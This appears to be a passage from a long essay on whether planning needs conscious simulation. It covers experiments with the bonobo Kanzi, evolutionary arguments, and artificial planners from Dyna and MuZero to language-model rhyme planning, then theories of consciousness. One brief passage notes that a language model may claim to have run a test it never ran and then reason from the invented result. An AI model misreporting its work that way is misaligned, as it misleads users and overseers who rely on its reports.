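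Kanzi got no reward for right answers about pretend juice or grapes, so he could not have learned the answers from rewards during the test. He scored 34 out of 50, and guessing would produce a score at least that high in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. He was also right on the first pretend-grape trial, according to ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend*.

Kanzi's scores were well short of perfect. If he followed the pretence on some trials and guessed on the rest, a score of 68% means that he followed it on about 36% of them. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies animal cognition, told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), that distraction could explain this. That is plausible in a game with no prize, but with scores this low, the result depends on a fairly small difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers.

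The test with real juice was meant to rule out that Kanzi believed the pitcher had really filled the empty cup. If he had believed this, he should have had no preference between that cup and the one with real juice. He usually chose the real juice, so he apparently distinguished it from the pretend juice. In Fleming and Michel's theory, a planner needs to make this distinction. The reality monitor they propose would also make percepts conscious, but Kanzi's choices are not evidence for or against that.

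The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggested another explanation to Science Media Centre Spain. Kanzi may have learned that the right answer is the cup with something in it. Given two cups that looked empty, he may have picked the one nobody had tipped out, in case it held something he could not see. The test with real juice does not rule this out, because an ape that thought there might be juice in one cup would still prefer a cup that obviously had some.

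A test with three cups could help show whether Kanzi had only been avoiding the cup that someone had tipped out. An experimenter could pretend to fill two cups, pretend to empty one of those, and leave the third alone. If Kanzi were only avoiding the tipped cup, he would split his choices between the other two. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* had already used three hiding places to test whether Kanzi could keep track of people and objects behind barriers, so that he could not succeed by elimination. He kept track of them even when they moved while out of sight. But the hidden people were really there, so following them required only a belief about where they were.

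Michael Tomasello, who compares the minds of apes and children, raises a different doubt in PBS's *Can apes play pretend?*. He suggests that Kanzi may have imagined juice going into a cup without keeping up the pretence that it was real, and would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself. Other apes have reportedly done this kind of thing. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes Viki, a chimpanzee raised by people in the mid-20th century, who pulled along a toy that did not exist and acted as if its string had caught on the furniture. Science News describes Panpanzee, a four-year-old chimpanzee who picked pretend bugs off herself, fed them to a doll and offered some to her caregiver.

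These anecdotes describe spontaneous pretending, which Kanzi's experiments lack, but they don't have the experiments' controls. An ape may also copy the movements of grooming or pulling because it enjoys them, while only the observers imagine the bug or the toy.

Kanzi died in 2025, so he can't be tested further. The primatologist Miquel Llorente told Science Media Centre Spain that Kanzi shows what bonobos are capable of, not what the average bonobo does in the forest. Bastos and Krupenye claim only that the ability is within the potential of "at least, an enculturated ape". Kanzi's training may have helped him express an ability that all bonobos have, or it may have created the ability. Testing apes with no symbol training would be the best way to find out which, but they would need another way to answer the experimenter's question.

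### The argument from shared ancestry

Mulcahy and Call argue that because bonobos and orangutans can both save tools for later use, the precursors of planning had evolved by the time of the last common ancestor of all great apes, some 14 million years ago. Bastos and Krupenye similarly date the capacity to represent pretend objects to the ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees and bonobos, 6 to 9 million years ago. It is simpler to suppose that several species inherited an ability from a common ancestor than that each evolved it separately.

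The argument is strongest when the behaviour is common among close relatives and rare outside the group. Some evidence fits this pattern. In experiments cited by Osvath and Persson, capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed to save an object for trade, and long-tailed macaques saved a tool only after extensive training. But Simon Reader, who studies innovation in animals, warned in Science News that testing only apes cannot show how widespread an ability is. Crows also choose tools for later use, which shows that similar behaviour can evolve more than once.

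Common ancestry also explains a mechanism only if the two species use the same one. People can prepare for an event by imagining it or just by knowing that it is likely. If a chimpanzee saves a hose, common ancestry makes it more likely that the chimpanzee does so in one of the ways people do, but it does not show which. The more an ape's task resembles one that people can do only by simulating events, the stronger the case for simulation in the ape. People can save a tool without simulating events, but they might need simulation to invent a hiding place for stones or to follow a game of pretence.

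Human brains have also changed since the split. Suddendorf and Corballis note that the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's after allowing for body size, and that the frontal pole, the very front of the brain, is considerably enlarged. Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex as a whole grew more than the rest of the brain. Such changes could have given humans a new way to plan or increased the capacity of one their ancestors already had.

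Even if apes and humans share a planning mechanism, that alone does not show that apes plan consciously. If humans could plan only by consciously simulating events, and apes had inherited the same mechanism, then apes would probably have conscious simulations too. This argument would be much stronger than any available for crows. But the human evidence does not establish that planning requires conscious simulation. People with aphantasia plan without visual images, and neural replay may run through sequences that people do not notice.

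Apes share ancestry with people and closely resemble them in their senses, emotions and brains, which is good reason to think they are conscious whether or not they plan. The planning experiments address the narrower question of whether an ape's experience ever includes events that are not happening. Suddendorf and Corballis point out that if it does, an ape could suffer from dreading a future pain as well as from the pain itself.

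Apes trained to use symbols are the animals best placed to report what they imagine. A chimpanzee called Panzee could point to the symbol for a hidden food and then show its location to a person who did not know it. Suddendorf and Corballis accept this as evidence that she knew where the food was, but note that trained apes had not used tense or told stories about what had happened or would happen. It would be useful to teach such apes a symbol for "pretend". If an ape learned to use it for an imaginary grape, and then applied it without prompting to an imaginary drink or chase, it would be reporting something about what it was imagining, and not only where food was hidden.

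## How artificial planners simulate outcomes

Engineers build simulation into many computer programs and can inspect every step of it, whereas researchers have to infer whether an ape or a rat simulates the future. These programs differ in what they simulate and in whether they do it when making a choice or beforehand, as practice.

### Practice between real steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1991. It adds a world model to a habitual controller. After each real step, a Dyna program does three things:

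1. It updates the stored value of the action it has just taken, using the habitual controller's rule.
2. It records in the world model where the action led and what reward followed.
3. It picks some actions it has tried before, looks up their results in the model, and applies the same rule to them as if they had just happened again.

Suppose a corridor leads from a start to a door and then to food worth 10. All values begin at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. On the first trip, the step to the door brings no reward, so its value stays at 0, while the value of the step from the door to the food rises to 5. A purely habitual program would have to walk the corridor again before the first step gained any value. Dyna can simulate the first step before the second trip, which raises its value to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. If it then simulates the second step and the first again,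 their values rise to 7.5 and 4.5 respectively.

In a maze from the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, a program that learns only from real steps takes about 25 trips to learn an efficient route. With five simulated steps for each real one, it takes about five trips, and with 50 it takes about three.

When Dyna has to choose, it only looks up its stored values. This complicates the devaluation test, because an animal that learned this way could pass without considering any outcome while it was choosing. Suppose the rat that valued the lever at 10 and the chain at 6 has a model that now records pellets as worth nothing. Five simulated presses during the night would reduce the lever's value to 5.9, so the rat would choose the chain on its first real attempt the next day.

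### Searching a tree of moves

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, simulates at the moment of choice. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described, does the same without knowing the rules. Both build up a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

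1. **Selection.** Starting from the present position, the program follows branches it has already explored, taking the action with the highest score at each one.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds the position that the next action would lead to. AlphaZero works out that position from the rules, and MuZero predicts it with a learned model.
3. **Evaluation.** A neural network estimates how good the new position is and which actions look promising from there.
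4. **Backup.** The program adds this estimate to the running average of every action on the path that led there.

The score in the first step is:

Score(a) = Q(a) + C × prior(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value so far of simulations that took action a. The prior is the network's initial estimate of how promising the action is, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions. C grows very slowly with N and stays close to 1.25 in a search of a few hundred simulations. The second term favours actions that look promising but have rarely been tried, and it shrinks as n(a) grows.

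Imagine such a program at the rat's fork, after four simulations. It has tried the hedge path three times and the short path once:

| | Hedge path | Short path |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After four simulations | 3 tries, average 0.50 | 1 try, average 0.60 |
| Score | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.94 | 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.98 |
| After five simulations | 3 tries, average 0.50 | 2 tries, average 0.40 |
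| Score | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The fifth simulation takes the short path because its score is slightly higher. It goes one step further than before, onto the open ground where the owl hunts, and the network's estimate of this position's value is only 0.2. Backup lowers the path's average to (0.6 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.4, and the sixth simulation goes back to the hedge. (The example leaves out rewards along the way and any discount.) MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari game, then favours the action it has tried most often.

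Tree search takes less computation than the planner's formula, which follows every branch to its end. It explores mainly the promising branches, stops partway along each one, and uses the network's estimate for the remainder. That estimate works much like a cached value, so the program plans the first part of each simulated future and relies on something like habit for the rest.

MuZero's model also leaves out most of the world. It turns the screen or board into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and predicts how each action would change that state. Training only requires the hidden state to predict the reward, the value of the position and the likely next action. The state need not contain enough information to redraw the board, or correspond to the true position at all. A rat with this kind of model could predict that the short path ends badly without representing an owl. Within its search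 tree, MuZero also doesn't check whether a move is legal or whether the game has already ended.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its play at Go continued to improve when they gave it ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

During training, the network also learns to predict the choices and values that the search arrives at, which improves its initial predictions and makes the next search more effective. By the end of training, the network played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to no search, because training had turned much of the planning into something closer to habit.

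### Learning inside a simulation

Dreamer, another family of programs, learns mostly in simulation and then acts without simulating. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published the work in 2025.

DreamerV3's world model compresses each image into a compact code (a latent representation). It uses the codes so far and a proposed action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The program practises by starting from a moment in its recorded experience and running the model forward for 16 steps without new images. An actor network picks the actions, and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Training then makes the actor more likely to pick actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. Hafner and colleagues call this process imagination,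 which here means only offline simulation.

DreamerV3 simulates 16 steps at a time and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. If rewards arrived at a steady rate, those 16 steps would contain only about 5% of the discounted total, so the critic has to estimate the other 95%.

In Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world, a player has to find or make a series of 12 items to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples, although they made blocks easier for the agents to break. With the same settings, DreamerV3 also did well on more than 150 other tasks. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 completes the diamond task only occasionally and suggests that its memory may be too short. Both can be true, since an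 agent can find diamonds during training and still fail in most games.

When DreamerV3 plays, its actor picks actions without looking ahead. The program uses its world model to track the present situation, but not to compare possible futures. It also depends on the kind of detail that MuZero can discard. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the model from learning to reconstruct its inputs, performance fell much more than when they stopped rewards and values from shaping it. A good simulation for planning can evidently contain very little of the scene or a great deal of it, depending on how the program learns.

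The next version, Dreamer 4, learns in a different order. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it first learns a world model from videos and the actions that went with them, then learns to predict rewards and choose actions, and finally improves its choices by practising inside the model. DreamerV3 remains a common point of comparison, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative of agents that learn in a latent space.

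"World model" now covers many other systems. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (August 2026) cites Marble, a model from the company World Labs, and world models for self-driving cars. It also cites WebWorld, which simulates the web, and Agent World Model, which generates artificial environments. Software agents train in both, as Dreamer trains in its own model. But a program that generates a convincing street or website only becomes a planner when something uses its predictions to choose an action.

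### Robots that test an action before moving

Mistakes can be more serious for a robot than for a game-playing program, because a robot can fall down the stairs. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, took an early interest in Dennett's Tower. In *Walterian Creatures* (2007), he proposed adding a floor for artificial creatures, named after the robot pioneer W. Grey Walter. A robot on this floor could simulate the evolution of its own body and rebuild parts of itself to suit a new planet.

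The robots he went on to build are closer to Dennett's Popperian creatures. Each has a simulator containing a model of the robot, its surroundings and any other robots nearby. Before moving, the robot simulates each possible next action, scores the results for safety, and rules out dangerous actions. Its ordinary controller then chooses from the remaining actions.

In an experiment that Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published in 2014, one robot stood in for a person walking towards a hole. A rescuer robot, which simulated outcomes, predicted the fall and moved to block the way, although nobody had trained it to do so. When two robots standing in for people approached the hole at once, the rescuer sometimes hesitated so long that it saved neither. Its simulations worked, but it had no good rule for choosing one to save and sticking with that choice.

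The biologist Holk Cruse and the computer scientist Malte Schilling designed a controller for a six-legged walker modelled on the stick insect. Most of the time, it walks by reflex-like rules that link each leg to its neighbours, with no planning at all. It also has an internal model of its body, which it uses in ordinary walking to coordinate its joints. If the legs end up in a position from which the next step would make the walker fall, the controller works through the following steps:

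1. It disconnects its commands from the real legs and stops.
2. It picks a movement that it would not normally make in this situation, such as stepping backwards with a middle leg.
3. It sends the command to the body model instead, and checks whether the simulated body stays up.
4. If the movement works, the real legs carry it out. If not, the controller tries another.

This is very close to Hesslow's idea of a covert action. The walker also shows that a Popperian creature can do without a map or a memory of past events, and can rely on a model of only its own body.

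Some newer robots combine this kind of test with a large learned model. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from video to predict abstract features of what will happen next. To move an object with a robot arm, it simulates several sequences of movements and compares each predicted result with a picture of the goal. The arm then makes the first movement of the best sequence, and the process starts again.

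### Plans in a network without a planner

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues built a network called DRC that learned to play Sokoban very well through model-free training. It had a memory and ran a few rounds of computation before each move, but had no world model or search procedure. Yet it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before acting, as one would expect of a planner.

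Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a specific fact from a network's activity, much as a decoder reads a location from place cells. For each square of the maze, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network built the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and changed them when one turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

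A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to point it towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. In similar levels with a box to push, it pushed the box the long way round in 56 to 81% of attempts. Alterations of the same size based on untrained probes worked in 4 to 34%. Researchers have not been able to alter replay in rats in this way.

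*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC network plans. Some of the network's channels, each a grid of activity laid over the maze, represent pushing or moving in a particular direction. Connections between neighbouring squares extend a route one square at a time, and so encode where each move would lead. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps so that another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold the plan, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

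This network is therefore "model-free" only in how engineers trained it. From reward alone, it learned part of a world model and a way to search it. It is less clear whether the network simulates events, because it marks a whole route on a map and builds part of that route backward from the target, in the opposite order to the events. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but they leave open whether such planning would emerge in networks and tasks generally. Sokoban's fixed grid suits a network that is itself laid out as a grid.

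### Looking ahead in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, writes a rhyming poem, it sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so it could instead improvise each line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

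Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

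Lindsey and colleagues' interventions support the view that these features affect what the model writes. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may often improvise.

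Studies of other models in 2026 disagree about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models by adding a pattern of activity at a single point near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They concluded that such planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

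Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation of a later word has to cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. The largest Qwen-3 model whose workings they traced met this standard in a simple case. Asked to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In couplets, however, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the rest of the line to lead to it.

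Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. In the larger models they studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models they tested, it did almost nothing, and only a change at the last word of the first line had an effect. Maar and colleagues had allowed changes at either place, using whichever worked better. A model that repeatedly retrieves the rhyme sound from "fright" would respond to a change at that word, even if it had not yet selected "night".

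Even the rabbit example is closer to having a goal than to simulating an outcome. The model had candidate endings and wrote towards one of them, but the experiment doesn't show that it simulated whole lines and compared them.

All of this happens inside the network, whereas many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Written reasoning can include a possible step, its consequences and a decision to reject it, with each sentence becoming input for the next. This can also be simulation, with the text serving as working memory that anyone can read. But the text is not a reliable record of what the network computes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Its internal activity showed that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit.

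### Simulating to learn and simulating to choose

The systems differ in when they simulate. Here, a system simulates "while acting" if the simulation helps select its next action, not if it merely runs between actions.

| System | Simulates to learn | Simulates while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Yes, between real steps | No, it looks up stored values |
| DreamerV3 | Yes, in stretches of 16 steps | No, the actor chooses directly |
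| AlphaZero and MuZero | Yes, the network learns from the searches | Yes, before each move |
| Winfield's robots | No | Yes, before each move |
| Cruse and Schilling's walker | No | Yes, but only when it is about to fall |
| V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm | No, it learns from recordings | Yes, before each movement |
| DRC in Sokoban | No, it learns from real moves | It builds and revises a plan, though perhaps not by simulating events in order |
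| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | No, it learns from text | It sometimes selects an ending in advance, without clear evidence of simulation |

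## Whether artificial planners perform the function claimed for consciousness

A chess program compares possible futures before it moves, and most people think it feels nothing. If they are right, the program either performs the function of experience in a planning animal by other means or does not need that function. Which is more plausible depends on what experience is supposed to contribute to planning.

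### Imagination as a design requirement

Some engineers have treated planning as part of what would make a machine conscious. In 2003 Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall proposed five axioms, each describing a mechanism that they thought any conscious agent needs:

1. **Depiction.** The agent has internal states that represent parts of the world around it.
2. **Imagination.** It can recall parts of the world or make up similar ones.
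3. **Attention.** It can select what to depict or imagine.
4. **Planning.** It can control sequences of imagined states in order to plan.
5. **Emotion.** It has affective states that evaluate planned actions and settle which one it performs.

In the planner's formula, depiction supplies the current state s, imagination supplies the next state s′, and emotion supplies the reward r. A first-person version of the list, published on Robohub, omits emotion and ends with the capacity to decide what to do.

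Aleksander (2009) describes the method as introspective. It breaks the idea of being conscious into elements that an engineer could build. But introspection reveals what a conscious adult can do, which may be much more than a creature needs in order to be conscious.

The axioms also give odd results for existing programs. DreamerV3 comes closer to depiction than MuZero because it can turn its internal codes back into images, but unlike MuZero, it does not plan while it plays.

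### Whether running a simulation is enough

If the rehearsal view counts any simulation as conscious, it must also count search programs as conscious. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) compares AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with animals that appear to solve problems by insight.

One of Halina's examples is a raven that found food hanging from a perch on a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, stepped on it, reached down for more and repeated this without error until it had the food. Psychologists who describe this behavior as insight suppose that the bird first simulated the actions, "consciously or not", in Halina's words. They also suppose that it understood general properties of objects that apply well beyond this problem.

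Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. Its search tries out moves it may never play, including some that its training does not favor, and evaluates them by the positions they lead to. She thinks this fits Dennett's idea of a Popperian creature. But AlphaGo lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human player can adapt to this rule, but AlphaGo cannot, because its inputs and training fit only the standard game.

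Halina allows that simulation can be unconscious, so she can say that AlphaGo simulates without addressing whether it has experiences. A defender of the rehearsal view who doubts that AlphaGo is conscious has to say that consciousness requires more than simulation.

Perhaps the simulation has to be like a scene. This would exclude MuZero, but it might include DreamerV3 and any program that generates convincing video. It would also exclude people with aphantasia, who seem to plan nearly as well as others.

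Another is that the simulation has to involve the planner itself. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the agent can learn from | Programs at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Only what is happening now | Those that learn from each action as they take it |
| Replay | Past events that it runs through again | Those that store their experience and reuse it |
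| Preplay | Possible events in a familiar setting, for present needs | Some that search with a learned model, such as MuZero |
| Mental time travel | Possible events in unfamiliar settings, for needs it may have later | None, as of 2022 |

Juliani and colleagues think that an agent needs a global workspace and mechanisms from two other theories of consciousness to reach the top level. Information generation theory holds that people are conscious of what the brain's model of the world generates, with or without current input from the senses. Attention schema theory adds a model of the agent's own attention. For example, when Marcel Proust's narrator tastes a cake dipped in tea, the taste enters the workspace, the generative model rebuilds his childhood, and the attention schema lets him know that he is the one remembering it.

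Some of the evidence for information generation theory comes from a patient with brain damage who could not consciously see the shape of a slot. She could still post a letter through it while it was in front of her, but failed if the experimenters removed it before she acted. Juliani and colleagues infer that she had lost both conscious experience of the slot's shape and the ability to maintain a model of the slot. The injury could have caused both losses without either depending on the other.

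Juliani and colleagues call mental time travel in the real world a kind of Turing test for access consciousness. Passing would be strong evidence of access consciousness, but failing would show little. K.C., for example, could not imagine his own future but was clearly conscious. They do not extend the claim to experience, which they say has no function by definition, since one can imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing. That conclusion is premature, because defining experience as what it is like to be in a state leaves open what the state does.

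Their survey also predates current language models, which can describe a plausible journey through a place they have never encountered, for a purpose someone has just invented. This may satisfy the requirement about unfamiliar settings, but it does not show that the model represents itself as the traveller.

The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on what counts as a self. Winfield's robots already have one in a weak sense, because their simulator includes a model of the robot. If that is enough, an ordinary engineering technique meets the requirement. If the robot has to be aware of itself, the requirement already includes the consciousness it was supposed to explain.

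### Making the simulation available

The rehearsal view could instead require the simulation to be globally available, so that memory, language and decision-making can all use it. In 2006 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan published a control system for a simulated robot. The system combined internal simulation with a global workspace, and an artificial counterpart of emotion helped select both the actions the robot performed and those it only simulated internally. Shanahan described these features as approximations to consciousness, imagination and emotion.

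In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) apply global workspace theory to language agents, programs that add components such as memory and planning to a language model. They argue that if the theory is right, such agents might be phenomenally conscious, or could become so with modest changes.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, discuss evidence that something like a workspace emerges in language models such as Claude. They think a conscious machine would need to be able to select information for deeper, flexible processing, and to monitor itself and use the results in its reasoning. In their view, information becomes conscious simply by entering the workspace, and machines could in principle mimic this. Someone who thinks experience requires something more will see this as an account of access to information rather than of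 experience.

Global availability distinguishes these systems from AlphaZero, whose search serves only to choose moves and train its network. But if global availability makes a state conscious, a state can be conscious without any simulation. Someone looking at a blank wall, for example, has the wall's colour in the workspace and need not be simulating anything. Planning is then just one use of conscious states.

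In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a suggestion that also places consciousness outside the simulation. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes his design for an intelligent machine, in which a module called the configurator prepares the other modules, including a world model, for each task.

LeCun thinks people have only one world-model engine, which a configurator has to set up for each situation. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*, he speculates that the configurator gives people the illusion of consciousness, and that a brain with room for many world models would not need a configurator. In an interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, he stresses that this is a hypothesis, not a theory.

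The hypothesis fits the difficulty people have in thinking hard about two things at once. It also implies that a program with a single fixed model, such as AlphaZero, would not need consciousness because it has nothing to reconfigure. But the hypothesis does not explain why a configurator would produce even the illusion of experience, since an operating system shares one processor among many programs and nobody thinks it has that illusion.

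### Separate stores for the real and the imagined

According to the reality-monitoring view, a planner has to keep its present situation, s, apart from the simulated ones, s′. Programmers usually build in this separation without much thought. MuZero puts the real position at the root of its search tree and the predicted positions on the branches. It never has to judge whether a position is real, because real and predicted positions are stored in different places. Winfield's robots similarly keep their simulator apart from the controller that moves them.

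DreamerV3 can produce a code for each moment in two ways, either using the current image or predicting without it, and training pushes the two codes to agree. The actor learns from predicted codes and then plays using codes based on images, so it helps if the two are hard to tell apart. A person whose imagination and perception were this similar would risk mistaking imagined events for real ones. DreamerV3 avoids this problem because it does not imagine possible futures while it plays.

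Fleming and Michel's argument begins from the claim that brains perceive and simulate with some of the same machinery, which creates the problem of telling the two apart. An engineer who starts from scratch can avoid this problem, so the reality-monitoring view can explain why planning programs do not need consciousness. But evolution might have avoided it too, perhaps by separating perception and simulation in time, as in the rat's theta cycle. Herzog and Doerig object that reality monitoring can run unconsciously, and their objection also applies to any program that has to learn to tell them apart.

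Separate stores do not prevent every kind of confusion. In 2020 Taher Jafferjee and colleagues studied Dyna-like programs whose models sometimes predict situations that cannot occur. If an impossible situation has a high value, the program can pass that value back to the real situation that supposedly leads to it, and then pursue a reward that does not exist. This resembles Hills and Butterfill's worry that simulations could corrupt an animal's records. But a program can avoid the error without judging each case, by following a fixed rule never to update the value of a real situation from a simulated one.

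Language models face something closer to the brain's problem of telling imagination from reality. When a model writes out its reasoning and also uses tools, imagined results appear in the same text as real ones from the tools. Programmers label the real results, but a model can still write that it has run a test when it has not, and then reason from the invented result. Such a system could benefit from learning to tell the two kinds of result apart.

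Some evidence suggests that language models can do something similar with their own words. In experiments Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model tended to call the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if the researchers had also added the corresponding concept to its earlier internal activity. The model seems to have checked the word against a record of that activity, though such abilities were unreliable. Recognizing one's own words is also a different task from distinguishing imagined events from real ones.

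### Rewards without feelings

A planning program needs a reward r as much as a rat does, and it gets r from its designers. AlphaZero receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its network learns to estimate which positions lead to wins. The rewards and estimates put outcomes on one scale and guide choice. If feeling does only this, a reward function and a learned value estimate can do it too.

Programs that learn to predict rewards can reproduce the pattern that Dickinson and Balleine found in rats. Suppose a planner has learned the values from the rat example, 10 for pellets and 6 for sugar. If its designers change the real value of pellets to 0, the planner still predicts 10 and keeps choosing the lever. If it then comes across one free pellet, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers its prediction to 5. Because this is less than the 6 it predicts for sugar, it switches to the chain without pressing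 the lever again. Like the rats, it has to sample the food before it can plan with the new value.

So incentive learning doesn't by itself show whether rats feel anything, because any planner that learns rewards only by encountering them will behave the same way.

A closer match to an animal would be a program whose rewards depend on bodily needs. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed such a model in 2014, in which the reward is how much an outcome reduces the distance between the body's present state and its ideal one:

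r = distance before − distance after

If a hungry animal is 10 units short of its ideal energy level, a pellet worth 4 units leaves it 6 short, so r is 10 − 6 = 4. If the animal is only 1 unit short, the same pellet takes it 3 units past the ideal, so r is 1 − 3 = −2. Subtraction alone makes the pellet less valuable as the animal fills up.

A program built this way would not have the interface problem that Dickinson and Balleine think pleasure solves, because the same program can read the energy level and use it in planning. As with reality monitoring, experience might be how animals handle a limitation that machines need not have. Perhaps nothing matters to the program, but it can still rank outcomes.

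### The systems side by side

| System | Rehearsal view: what it simulates | Reality-monitoring view: whether it has to tell imagined from sensed | Felt-value view: where values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Single steps it has taken before | No, the program handles real and simulated steps separately | Designers' rewards, then stored values |
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Branching futures, used for choosing moves and for training | No, the search tree keeps them apart | Wins or game scores, then learned estimates |
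| DreamerV3 | Sequences that it can turn into images | No, and training makes the two kinds of code alike | Designers' rewards, then learned estimates |
| Winfield's robots | Scenes that include the robot itself | No, the simulator is separate | Safety scores written by designers |
| Shanahan's robot | Interactions with its surroundings, shared through a workspace | No, separate internal and external loops handle them | An artificial counterpart of emotion |
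| Language model that writes out its reasoning and uses tools | Possible steps and results, available to later reasoning | Partly, since labels help but everything is in one stream of text | Training, usually with no explicit reward while it writes |

The by-product view has no column because none of these systems could be evidence for or against it. If a planner has no experience, its computations work without it, and even if it has experience, that experience might contribute nothing. Some planning in these machines can be given a full causal explanation that never mentions experience, which may make the view more attractive. But a full description of a rat's neurons would not mention experience either, unless someone had already identified it with certain neural activity.

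### Planning among the indicators of consciousness

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report that derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, summarise its approach, which is to check whether an AI system has the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. Planning is not an indicator under that name, but several related features are:

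- **Agency.** The system learns from feedback and pursues goals, especially if it can respond flexibly when goals compete.
- **A model of its own effects.** It models how its outputs change its inputs and uses this in perception or control. The report lists this under embodiment.
- **Reality monitoring.** It can distinguish reliable perceptual representations from noise. A related indicator requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong tendency to update those beliefs according to what the monitor finds.

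*Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that most of the theories in the report refer to agency, and that some require stronger forms of it. AlphaZero has agency only in a narrow sense because it never has to weigh one goal against another. MuZero's world model comes close to the second indicator, but neither program has anything like the third. Fleming and Michel were among the report's authors, and its monitoring indicators are much closer to their view than to the rehearsal view.

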